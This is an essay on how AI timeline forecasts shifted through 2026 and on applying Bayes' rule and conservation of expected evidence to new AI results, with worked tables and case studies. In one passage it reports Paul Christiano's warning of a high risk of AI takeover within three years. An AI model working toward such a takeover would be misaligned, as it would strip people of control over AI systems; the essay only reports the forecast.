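By April 2026 Kokotajlo's forecast was mid-2028, and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained the changes in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. New models had stayed on the fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a straight line from the record of about 1.5 hours, the shorter doubling time brings the date forward by 18 months,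 and the lower requirement brings it forward by another 6. The lower requirement is harder for others to check because it reflects one person's impression of one model, while the shorter doubling time reflects a measurement.

### METR's study inside Anthropic

The largest revision followed a study of a single company, Anthropic. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal test scores, records of training compute and staff surveys, and held about fifteen interviews. On 5 November they published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

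METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR based this on scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

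The estimate depends on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's own published estimate, which left out the newest of its unreleased models, had been 1.7.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speedup by October 2026, but thought other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year. However, thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's warning that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more data came in.

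Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said publicly that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

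The baseline is another difficulty. METR itself cautioned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier models scored below their real ability. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic got its one-time gain from reasoning training late, its progress would also appear to accelerate, even if AI contributed nothing to its research.

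### Back to 2027

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Progress was 1.9 times the old rate, and attributing 80% of that 0.9 increase to AI gives a speedup of 1.72. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4%. The speedup also came about five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

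Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in thezvi. AI reaches this milestone when a company would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo's median had been around the end of 2028. All the group's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually every task by the end of that year.

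They tried several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line growth in research taste at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the speedup gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
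| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because nearly every row relies on Anthropic's data or on METR's interpretation of it. If METR attributed too much of the acceleration to AI, the dates in several rows would all move later. The dates in the last row also depend on how the speedup grew in the recent past. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the model gave later dates, because runs that passed through both points were growing more slowly.

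Paul Christiano, who helped invent training AI from human feedback, gave a similarly urgent forecast in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that month. *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell* (Forbes Australia, November 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". On a podcast with Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano said that AI was on pace for very rapid progress and that a takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months, according to thezvi. These forecasts are about losing control of AI, which need not happen when AI reaches any particular level of ability. Christiano has not always expected the fastest outcome, as the lost bet on the Mathematical Olympiad shows.

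Mowshowitz also thinks a superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027, but he puts the chance somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### What else could explain the speedup

The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later had doubts. His *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. According to a model by Greenblatt, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI.

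Tadepalli also doubts the reported productivity gains. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, but some readers cited them to argue that AI could explain the whole acceleration. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold gain would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's compute, to keep the newest models rather than go back to GPT-5.2. That implies the newest models make people work about 1.3 times as fast, but make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

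The OpenAI figure is probably too low for this purpose, because GPT-5.2 was already a useful assistant and the comparison leaves out whatever it contributed. But multiplying 1.12 from AI by 1.24 from experiment compute gives 1.39, almost exactly the acceleration METR found across all developers. The match may be a coincidence, but it shows that a fairly ordinary explanation fits one of METR's estimates, though 1.39 is well below the 1.9 for Anthropic alone.

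### Minutes of real work

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, criticizes the time horizon itself. In September 2026 OpenAI published data on how often its AI systems succeeded at tasks of different lengths in the company's own research, and Google DeepMind later released a similar chart. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculates that Google's systems were 80% reliable on tasks of about 9 minutes and OpenAI's on tasks of about 16 minutes. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. The 16-minute figure already includes an upward adjustment for vague instructions and broken tools.

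Some gap is expected because METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and someone who knows a particular codebase may be up to ten times as fast. An hour-long benchmark task can therefore correspond to a few minutes of an insider's work. A constant gap also matters less than its size suggests. A factor of 41 is 5.4 doublings, which delays a forecast by 21 months if horizons double every four months. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If so, no fixed correction would make the extrapolation accurate.

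Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which came out before Naam's essay, gives a very different estimate. It estimates that 50% horizons are 2 or 3 times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than on METR's tasks, and finds no sign that this gap is growing rapidly. For software tasks that are easy to check, it estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks.

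Part of the disagreement may come from the 80% standard. If one real task in ten fails for reasons unrelated to its length, such as a missing file, a model must succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it may manage that only on very short tasks. The 50% horizon would change much less. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove such failures, but it is hard to know whether it removes enough of them. Four months of data from one company is also a short record for judging a growth rate.

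Naam's figures weaken the extrapolation in the time-horizon table more than they weaken METR's study of Anthropic, which relied on capability scores and internal records instead of task lengths. But they are evidence against the idea that AI can already do long stretches of research alone. METR's interviews support the same conclusion, since Anthropic's staff described AI mainly as an assistant.

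### From an AI researcher to general intelligence

A superhuman AI researcher would still not be generally intelligent by most definitions. The AI Futures model assumes that more AI research would close the gap, and that such a system could do this research quickly. Tadepalli notes that people who forecast later dates usually reject this step. They think progress in other fields depends on data that can only be gathered slowly from the real world. METR's study of one AI company provides no evidence on that question.

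In the median run of the AI Futures model that fits METR's speedup, AI systems matched a median human researcher's research taste in September 2026. METR's updated time-horizon study, from that November, included tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's employees did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Anthropic's unreleased models may be better, and designing evaluations is only one kind of research. But an ordinary researcher would probably produce a useful design now and then, so the runs that reach a superhuman researcher by February 2027 probably start with too high a level of research taste.

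## How much a surprising result should change a forecast

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky heard that OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, wouldn't have many more parameters than GPT-3. OpenAI could easily afford a model ten times the size. If it wasn't building one, Yudkowsky wrote in an online discussion, an obvious guess was that "Stack More Layers" had stopped working at about GPT-3's level. Someone replied that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also said GPT-4 would use far more compute, so the company might have found a better use for compute than adding parameters. Yudkowsky answered that this would be a very different and unnerving development.

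GPT-4 used about 65 times as much compute as GPT-3 and was far more capable. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, so the rumour about its parameters remains unconfirmed. Even if true, the rumour would have been weak evidence that scaling had stalled. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a model of GPT-3's size should train on twelve times as much text as GPT-3 had. A lab that had worked this out would stop adding parameters for a while even if scaling still worked.

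In March 2023, Yudkowsky admitted the error in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, published as *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He had expected the field to need at least one more discovery as big as the transformer before it got near general intelligence. Instead, OpenAI had probably taken GPT-3's architecture, used perhaps 20 times the compute, and ended up close to the threshold. He said he was trying not to repeat the mistake, so he now took seriously that GPT-5 might be more clearly a general intelligence.

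Yudkowsky underestimated only how far stacking layers would get by itself. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* reports his view that a later GPT plus "a few other things" could be dangerous enough to threaten human existence. How much GPT-4 should have changed his forecast, or anyone else's, depends on which claims it was evidence against.

### Three hypotheses and one surprising gain

Suppose a forecaster considers three hypotheses: larger pretraining runs are enough for general intelligence, scale is enough only when combined with other methods such as reasoning training, or scaling stalls before it gets there. The forecaster assigns them prior probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Then a new model does much better than its predecessor. Suppose the probability of a gain that large was 0.6 under the first hypothesis, 0.5 under the second and 0.2 under the third.

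Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities. The forecaster multiplies each starting probability by the matching answer, then divides each product by the sum of the products (here 0.40) so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

| Hypothesis | Before | Probability of the gain | Product | After the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining scale suffices | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Scale plus other methods suffices | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
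| Scaling stalls | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The probability of a stall halves. But the gain barely helps settle whether pretraining is enough by itself, since the odds between the top two rows only move from 1:2 to 3:5. Anyone who took GPT-4 as proof that pretraining alone would reach general intelligence was reading too much into the result.

To forecast when general intelligence will arrive, the forecaster also needs a timeline for each hypothesis. Suppose the chances of general intelligence within ten years are 80% if pretraining suffices, 60% if scale needs other methods and 10% if scaling stalls. The overall chance then rises from 44% before the gain to 56% after it. A result that halved the probability of a stall has therefore raised the ten-year forecast by 12 points, which is a real change but much smaller than people tend to assume after a big release.

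Much depends on the 0.2 in the last row. Someone who expects a stall could fairly object that it may well not come until 2030, and that we should expect large gains until then. If we raise the 0.2 to 0.4, the probability of a stall falls only to 0.33. But a hypothesis that allows a stall at any time rules out very little, so a disappointing model wouldn't support it much either.

Only the ratios between the three answers affect the final probabilities, so it makes no difference how surprising the gain was overall. Answers of 0.06, 0.05 and 0.02 would have given exactly the same result. But very low numbers in every row are a warning that the true explanation may be missing from the list. If the forecaster had set aside 2% for "something I haven't thought of", and such a cause would produce a gain like this half the time, the lower answers would raise that 2% to 20%.

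Something like this happened with the MATH benchmark in 2022, when forecasters hadn't allowed for a model that wrote out its working. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern Branwen (2022) predicted at least one unexpected shift in the next two years and suggested that it might come in mathematics. In a later note, Branwen concluded that the shift was the public's reaction to ChatGPT.

### If the gain hadn't come

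If the model had been disappointing, the forecaster should have raised the probability of a stall from 0.40 to about 0.53. The probabilities of *no* large gain are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. Multiplying them by the same priors gives 0.08, 0.20 and 0.32, and dividing these by their total, 0.60, gives 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53.

Before the model came out, the forecaster thought a large gain had a 40% chance. The average of the two possible outcomes for "scaling stalls" is therefore

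0.40 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.53 = 0.40

which is where the forecaster started. This is called conservation of expected evidence. If one outcome would lower a probability, the other has to raise it, and the two changes must cancel once each is weighted by its chance of happening.

People often break this rule by planning to become more confident whatever happens. For example, someone might say that a strong GPT-4 would show that scaling works, but that a weak one would show only that OpenAI had made mistakes. That person should either be more confident already or give the strong result less weight.

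Hindsight, by contrast, makes forecasters update too little. Branwen describes how researchers first scoffed at GPT-3, then half a year later called it an obvious extrapolation that they had seen coming. If a result was obvious under every hypothesis, it gives forecasters no reason to change their minds about any of them. Forecasters can prevent this only by writing down their probabilities before they see the result.

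### Expecting to change one's mind

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith noticed that people who hadn't worried about AI became much more worried each time a better model came out. This made sense for those who hadn't expected such progress, but many had expected it and could have worried in advance. Carlsmith advises imagining the coming models now and adjusting one's level of concern now by as much as one expects it to change later.

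A good forecaster's possible updates should average to zero when weighted by their probability. People often simplify this to the claim that a good forecaster can't know the direction of the next update, which Carlsmith points out is wrong. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to read the result will almost certainly become a little more confident, but the 1% chance of a very large move the other way balances this out.

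Carlsmith's main example uses GPT-6, which was still a distant prospect in 2023. It assumes an 80% chance that the model will be frighteningly capable, with a 50% chance of an AI catastrophe if it is and a 10% chance if it isn't. The overall estimate before the model's release should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But someone who has never pictured such a capable model may say 10% beforehand and then jump to 50% when it arrives, even though that was the most likely outcome.

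The larger a possible increase in a forecast, the less likely a forecaster should think it is. Suppose a forecaster gives an event probability p and sees a chance q of later giving it k times as much. Even if the probability fell to zero in every other case, today's figure would have to be at least q × k × p, so q can be at most 1/k. A forecaster should therefore think it at most 50% likely that a probability will double, and at most 10% likely that it will grow tenfold.

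Suppose a forecaster gives general intelligence a 5% chance by 2030, but also thinks there's a 70% chance that next year's models will be good enough to raise that forecast to 15%. Those beliefs are inconsistent, because a 70% chance of a 15% forecast implies a probability of at least 10.5% today. Either the 5% is too low, or next year's models should raise the forecast by less.

Carlsmith's 2021 report failed a similar check. It gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then, which together imply only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives. Carlsmith soon realised that anyone actually facing machines that outdid people in science and strategy would be more frightened than that, and more than doubled the 5% estimate without needing new evidence.

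Carlsmith also gives a case where a forecaster should expect to move away from the truth for a while. A boat has an 80% chance of meeting a waterfall in two miles, and one waterfall in ten is deadly. If there is no waterfall, a sign will say so after one mile. The chance of death starts at 8%, will probably rise to 10% after a mile when no sign appears, and will then very likely drop to zero once the boat survives the waterfall. Similarly, someone who thinks advanced AI is likely and probably safe should expect to get more worried as it approaches, but only by an amount that their current probabilities already imply.

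These rules are meant for estimates that someone has thought through. If an old estimate was careless, Carlsmith would rather say "oops" and move to the right number at once than move gradually to look consistent. Someone who realizes in 2026 that they had never seriously considered AI doing research has no reason to keep their new estimate close to the old one.

### A run of errors in the same direction

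A forecaster can do everything right and still make several underestimates in a row. Suppose a benchmark is improving by either 20 points a year or 10, and the forecaster thinks these equally likely, so the first forecast is a gain of 15. If the true rate is 20, that forecast will be about 5 points too low. Yearly scores are noisy, so suppose each one favours the faster rate by only 3 to 1. The forecaster's probability for the faster rate rises to 75% after the first score and 90% after the second, and the next two forecasts are 17.5 and 19. All three forecasts are too low, though by less each time.

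When a slow-moving trend is uncertain, a run of errors on one side may only mean that forecasters are still learning what the trend is, though it would be a warning sign if the errors didn't shrink. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay makes this point by citing work by the economists Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson on charts that seem to show financial markets revising their interest-rate forecasts predictably. Benjamin Todd's forecasts for 2025 and 2026, which often took a middle value between a fast trend and a slow one, went wrong in a similar way.

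A correction that fits one AI forecast can make another worse. In Steinhardt's 2021 contest, forecasters expected the best MMLU score to rise by 13 points in a year, and it rose by 24, or 1.85 times as much. But *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. Its authors first estimated that actual progress ran at roughly 0.65 times the predicted pace. Multiplying the predicted pace by 1.85 would have produced a forecast nearly three times as fast as actual progress.

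The two errors came from different people answering different questions. The MMLU forecasters were mostly generalists extrapolating a new exam, while *AI 2027* was written by people who already expected extremely fast progress and had built it into their schedule. Even for the same question, a correction can become outdated. Steinhardt's own forecast for MMLU a year later was close to the result, so multiplying it by 1.85 would have made it worse. The overshoot in *AI 2027* is also not a safe basis for slowing forecasts of everything else in the scenario, because by November 2026 its authors judged that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of its schedule.

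A record of underestimates is useful when the new question resembles the old ones in subject and in how people made their forecasts. Twenty underestimates of progress on exams and contest mathematics are a reason to raise the forecast for the next mathematics benchmark, but they are very little help in predicting when a robot will load a washing machine.

### Results that share a cause

Suppose the new model in the example also does surprisingly well on a second exam. If the forecaster treats this result as independent of the first and uses the same probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the chance of a stall falls from 0.20 to less than 0.09. But a model that has improved generally will do better on most exams. Once the first result is known, the second might have probabilities of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.80 under the three hypotheses. The chance of a stall would then fall only to 0.18.

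It is easy to miss that results share a cause when they arrive separately, as when a lab announces an exam score in March, a competition win in May and a jump in sales in July. Forecasters can test for a shared cause by asking how surprising a later result would still be to someone who knew only about an earlier one.

Forecasters should treat disappointments the same way as successes. Suppose a forecaster expects four of ten separate releases to show large gains, and exactly four do. Updating on all ten, treated as independent, lowers the probability of a stall from 0.40 to 0.25. Updating on only the four successes lowers it to about 0.01. Failures are easy to ignore because there is nearly always an excuse, such as a bad training run or an unfair test. Such excuses are sometimes valid, but successes can sometimes be validly explained away too.

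GPT-5 shows why a disappointing result needs to be compared with a written forecast. According to Rob Wiblin, the model was exactly on the existing trend, yet the public saw it as a flop. Someone who had expected the trend to continue should have changed their forecast very little, and only someone who had expected more had reason to move their forecast to a later date.

Changing a definition partway through can make any of these calculations misleading. If "scaling works" meant larger pretraining runs before the result and includes reasoning training afterwards, the forecaster has changed the hypothesis after seeing the evidence. Critics can make the same mistake by asking for a different kind of intelligence each time a model passes a test. Sometimes a better definition is worth adopting, as when Cotra decided that automating AI research mattered more than automating every remote job. But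 the forecaster should then work out what the old evidence implies under the new definition, and report that change separately from the effect of any new result.

Serious doubts about a method greatly weaken the evidence it provides, but don't eliminate it. Suppose a sound method would produce a certain graph with probability 0.6 when AGI is near and 0.2 when it is far, a ratio of 3. A worthless method would produce the graph with probability 0.5 either way. If there is an even chance that the method is worthless, the combined probabilities are 0.55 and 0.35, and the ratio falls to about 1.6. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* quotes Witkin, a critic of METR's time-horizon graph, as claiming that "the proper update is zero". Taken literally, this means the graph would be just as likely to look as it does whether general intelligence is near or far, which is a very strong claim to make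 about even a flawed measurement.

### GPT-3, disappointing and decisive

Branwen recalls an early consensus that GPT-3 was over 100 times larger than GPT-2 but scored only moderately better on benchmarks. One reaction was titled "A Disappointing Paper." Branwen treated the same model as a turning point in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. In late 2021, nostalgebraist still thought that nearly everyone was either too impressed by the scaling of language models or not impressed enough.

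People who disagreed about GPT-3 were answering different questions. Some wanted to know whether it was the best system for a given task, and they could reasonably find it disappointing, since smaller models trained for that task often did better. Others wanted to know whether loss would keep falling on the same trend as models grew, and it did. Anyone who expected an early stall had given that result a low probability, so it was strong evidence against their view, however poor the task scores looked.

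It was reasonable to be disappointed by the scores, but a mistake to treat them as the only evidence. A forecaster could have avoided this mistake by asking in 2019 what a model 100 times larger would look like if scaling were about to fail.

### Alex Irpan's three forecasts

The robotics researcher Alex Irpan has published an unusually clear record of changing AGI forecasts. *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (Irpan, 2020) revised forecasts from 2015, and a 2024 post revised them again. Both posts define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds people at almost all (95% or more) economically valuable work.

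| | 2015 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by | 2045 | 2035 | 2028 |
| 50% chance by | 2050 | 2045 | 2045 |
| 90% chance by | 2070 | 2070 | 2070 |
| Share of progress due to compute | 50% | 65% | 80% |

In 2020, Irpan changed the forecast partly by widening its range of dates. Irpan had been surprised more often than seemed right, and in both directions. Learning from unlabelled data had improved much faster than expected, while transferring skills between tasks had improved more slowly. Frequent surprises in both directions are a sign of overconfidence, which a wider range corrects. The old forecast had also put 40% of the probability into just five years, which Irpan now found absurd.

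Another part of the change came from thinking harder. Irpan had judged AI's prospects by how difficult research was with the tools of the day, and hadn't allowed for better tools. Ten separate tools that each improve by a factor of 1.26 together give a tenfold gain. Irpan says GPT-3 prompted the essay, but it didn't cause the new dates, which Irpan had already changed before people began playing with it. Irpan admits that choosing ten years rather than five or fifteen was a gut feeling.

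In 2024 Irpan weighed two hypotheses, that scaling is enough and that the field will need ideas far from current methods. The evidence favoured scaling, so Irpan moved the date by which AGI had a 10% chance of arriving to 2028, and raised the chance of AGI by 2035 from 10% to 25%. By Carlsmith's limit, Irpan should have given such a rise at most a 40% chance in 2020, and it isn't suspicious for an event with that probability to happen.

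The unchanged 50% date of 2045 is odder. If AGI by 2045 is more likely when scaling is enough, then greater confidence in scaling should raise the probability of AGI by 2045, as well as by earlier dates, and move the median at least slightly earlier. The forecast is still consistent if Irpan had also come to expect a longer wait in the case where scaling fails.

Irpan also recorded what the 2020 post got wrong. The post guessed that making a next-token predictor follow a user's intent would be very hard, but ordinary fine-tuning on examples of instructions was enough for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to beat an untuned one with 175 billion. As an exercise, Irpan had also written down the most plausible story of how AGI might come soon, in which a useful app funds ever larger training runs. Irpan thought the story needed too many things to go right, but most of them later happened. Writing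 it was still useful because it gave Irpan a list of steps to watch.

### Metaculus in 2022

A plot of the dates Metaculus users predicted for general AI shows them drifting slowly later through 2021, then moving sharply earlier in 2022 and 2023. One reader was puzzled that the turn seemed to come around December 2021, before Chinchilla, PaLM and the other famous results of 2022. Another suggested that people had begun to notice what models could do with a chain of thought. The data may be too noisy to date the turn to a particular month.

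A straight line fitted to the forecasts from 2022 onwards falls by sixteen years per year. Extended, it puts the arrival of AGI on October 31, 2023. The line is a good test of the forecasters, although nobody took it seriously as a forecast of AI. If the forecasters had expected to cut another sixteen years over the next twelve months, they should have cut most of those years immediately.

Whether the users did anything wrong depends on the shape of the fall. One large drop in early 2022 followed by a flat stretch, which is how another reader saw the plot, would be the right response to a big surprise. A steady slide over two years would suggest that people were taking in the same news a little at a time. The noise makes it hard to tell which happened.

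### Rob Wiblin's reversal

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, released at the end of January 2026, the podcaster Rob Wiblin explained why AGI forecasts had moved earlier after OpenAI's first reasoning models and then later than where they had started. A text version, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, argues that AI had steadily become a bit more useful throughout these swings in mood. Wiblin later called the episode perhaps "the worst-timed thing I've ever published", since the mood had reversed again by the time it came out.

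A commenter on Carlsmith's essay calculated how much a reasonable forecaster's probability can swing. Someone at 20% should expect at most a two-thirds chance of reaching 30%, and someone at 30% should expect at most a seven-eighths chance of falling back to 20%. The chance of going up, down and up again is therefore at most 39%, and the chance of ten full round trips is less than half a percent. Three swings in eighteen months don't show that a forecaster is unreasonable, but someone who changes their mind with every release is probably reacting to the mood.

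In July, Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, went through the year's evidence and sorted it.

| Evidence | Effect on Wiblin's date for AGI |
|---|---|
| Useful AI agents arrived about a year early | Sooner |
| Revenue grew faster than almost anyone expected | Sooner |
| Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its work | Sooner |
| Anthropic's Mythos made a sudden jump in ability | Sooner |
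| Long reasoning cost less than Wiblin had thought | Sooner |
| An OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry | Unclear |
| Time horizons kept doubling every four months | None |
| Models were still bad at messy real-world tasks | Later |

On net, the forecast moved about one year earlier. That is a modest change, given that five pieces of evidence pointed to an earlier date and only one to a later date, but it is probably about right because several of the five overlap. Better coding agents alone would explain much of the revenue and much of the reported speedup at Anthropic, so the five may have only three separate causes.

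Wiblin's treatment of the time horizon is a good example of not updating twice on the same trend. The growth was remarkable, but he had expected it. A result that confirms a forecast should still move it slightly, because the trend might have broken. On reasoning costs, Wiblin corrected his earlier view. In January he had thought that more than half of the progress in 2025 might have come from letting models think longer at growing expense. Redwood Research then found that the cost of METR's tasks had stayed at around 3% of what a person would charge, even as the tasks got longer.

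The disappointing evidence came from businesses run by AI models. A café in Stockholm went from $18,000 in the bank to $2,000 in two months, and a shop in San Francisco went from $94,000 to $64,000 in three. In a simulated vending business, models made about $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier, but a good human player should make over $60,000. These results are weak evidence because new cafés run by people often fail too. Wiblin still counted them, though many people in a hurry to revise their forecast dates would have left them out.

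Two of Wiblin's judgements were soon out of date. He found it slightly surprising that AI hadn't achieved more in mathematics, and within months it had solved hundreds of open problems. He also took Anthropic's next model as a sign that progress had returned to its old rate. On this view, the jump with Mythos came from an unusually large pretraining run, and similar jumps would follow only when a lab trained a model larger than any before it, every year or two. METR's study of Anthropic later found a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Wiblin had warned that two data points, two months apart, couldn't settle the matter, and that another acceleration shouldn't shock anyone.

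### Were the November updates late?

When METR published that study in November 2026, several forecasters brought their dates forward by years. Zvi Mowshowitz, in thezvi, agreed with the direction but thought many people were catching up on updates they had failed to make earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving, so he thought the findings of a METR report from inside Anthropic should have been no surprise. "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago," he wrote. He also worried that some people were now overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default.

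How much an independent confirmation should change a forecast depends on how far the reader already trusted the company's account of itself. Suppose a reader gives Anthropic's claim of a large acceleration a 50% chance of being true. METR would confirm the claim 90% of the time if it were true and, since outsiders can also be misled, 30% of the time if it were false. Confirmation would then raise the reader's probability to 75%. A reader who started at 80% would go to 92%. Both readers learn something from the independent check, but the more trusting one learns less because they already mostly believed the claim.

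The charge is fair against anyone who privately believed the companies and was waiting for permission to say so. It is less fair against those who had good reason for doubt, since companies gain from sounding as if they are ahead. The AI Futures Project is harder to judge. In the most aggressive version of its model, a speedup that large had less than a 4% chance, so its earlier numbers did imply a big revision. But after a result that improbable, forecasters should also question the model and the new measurement, instead of only moving the model's dates.

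### Trend lines against surprises

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano have disagreed for years about which kind of evidence deserves more trust. Christiano extrapolates trends in measures such as benchmark scores and revenue, and felt that GPT-3 fitted this approach much better than Yudkowsky's. In their 2021 exchange, another participant plotted language models' scores on a standard body of text and found that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend.

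Branwen replied that this missed everything interesting about GPT-3. Nobody had used the curve in 2018 to predict that a model at that point on it would learn new tasks from a few examples. Nobody could say either at what point a model would be able to break into computers. The overall curve might be smooth only because it averages thousands of skills that each appear suddenly. Yudkowsky added that even if AI ended the world, someone could probably look back and find a smooth line underneath.

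Christiano answered that he was happy to use trends to predict benchmark scores or how much people would pay for AI's work. If Yudkowsky thought these were the wrong measures, Christiano said, he should propose others. Yudkowsky thought it was much harder to pick the right milestone in advance than to recognise it afterwards. A commenter challenged Yudkowsky to name a sudden jump that Christiano didn't expect, and to bet on it. Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about which past advances counted as jumps. In a published conversation with Yudkowsky and Cotra, Christiano objected that Yudkowsky overestimated the leap made by AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. He also asked Yudkowsky what he thought a graph of chess programs' strength over time would look like.

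Bayes' rule supports Christiano on one point. Someone who predicts surprises without saying which ones spreads their probability over many outcomes, so they gain little credibility when one of them happens. Even though Yudkowsky won their bet on the Mathematical Olympiad, someone who had thought the two equally credible should now favour Yudkowsky by only about 2 to 1.

Yudkowsky and Branwen have the stronger argument about what can be predicted from a trend. OpenAI, for example, didn't learn from its models' losses what its next models would be able to do. Forecasters should trust a trend line for the quantity on the chart, where simple extrapolation has been hard to beat. They should trust it much less for a milestone that nobody has tied to a point on the chart, and should give such a milestone a wide range of dates that includes very early ones.

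Christiano's views have since changed a lot. In a March 2026 remark that Wiblin quotes, he placed the present at around the 90th percentile of his 2021 timelines and said there were no longer strong quantitative signs against transformative AI coming soon. If this means that progress had been faster than in nine out of ten of the futures he had imagined, it is a clear miss but not a damning one, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster will be that far off in one direction about one time in ten.

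### A short procedure

*Some of my predictable updates on AI*, a post responding to Carlsmith, lists its author's predictions for the coming year and how the author should update if each one turns out to be wrong. A forecaster can do the same for any important release, doing most of the work before the result is known.

1. Choose one target, such as a superhuman AI researcher, and write down its definition. List the main hypotheses about how AI could reach it or fall short, with a probability for each and a few percent for causes not on the list.
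2. For each hypothesis, estimate how probable a strong result is. Work out what the probabilities would become after a strong result and after a weak one.
3. Check that the average of those two outcomes, weighted by their chances, equals today's forecast. If it doesn't, change today's forecast or the estimates before going on.
4. When the result arrives, look for its cause. If an earlier result with the same cause is already in the forecast, use only the surprise that remains.
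5. Update the hypotheses, then recalculate the dates from them. Don't move the dates directly by feel.
6. Keep a list of every result, including dull and disappointing ones. After ten or so on similar questions, check whether the errors lean one way, and correct future forecasts on those questions only.
7. If the old number now looks careless, replace it, and record that as a correction so that nobody later mistakes it for the effect of new evidence.
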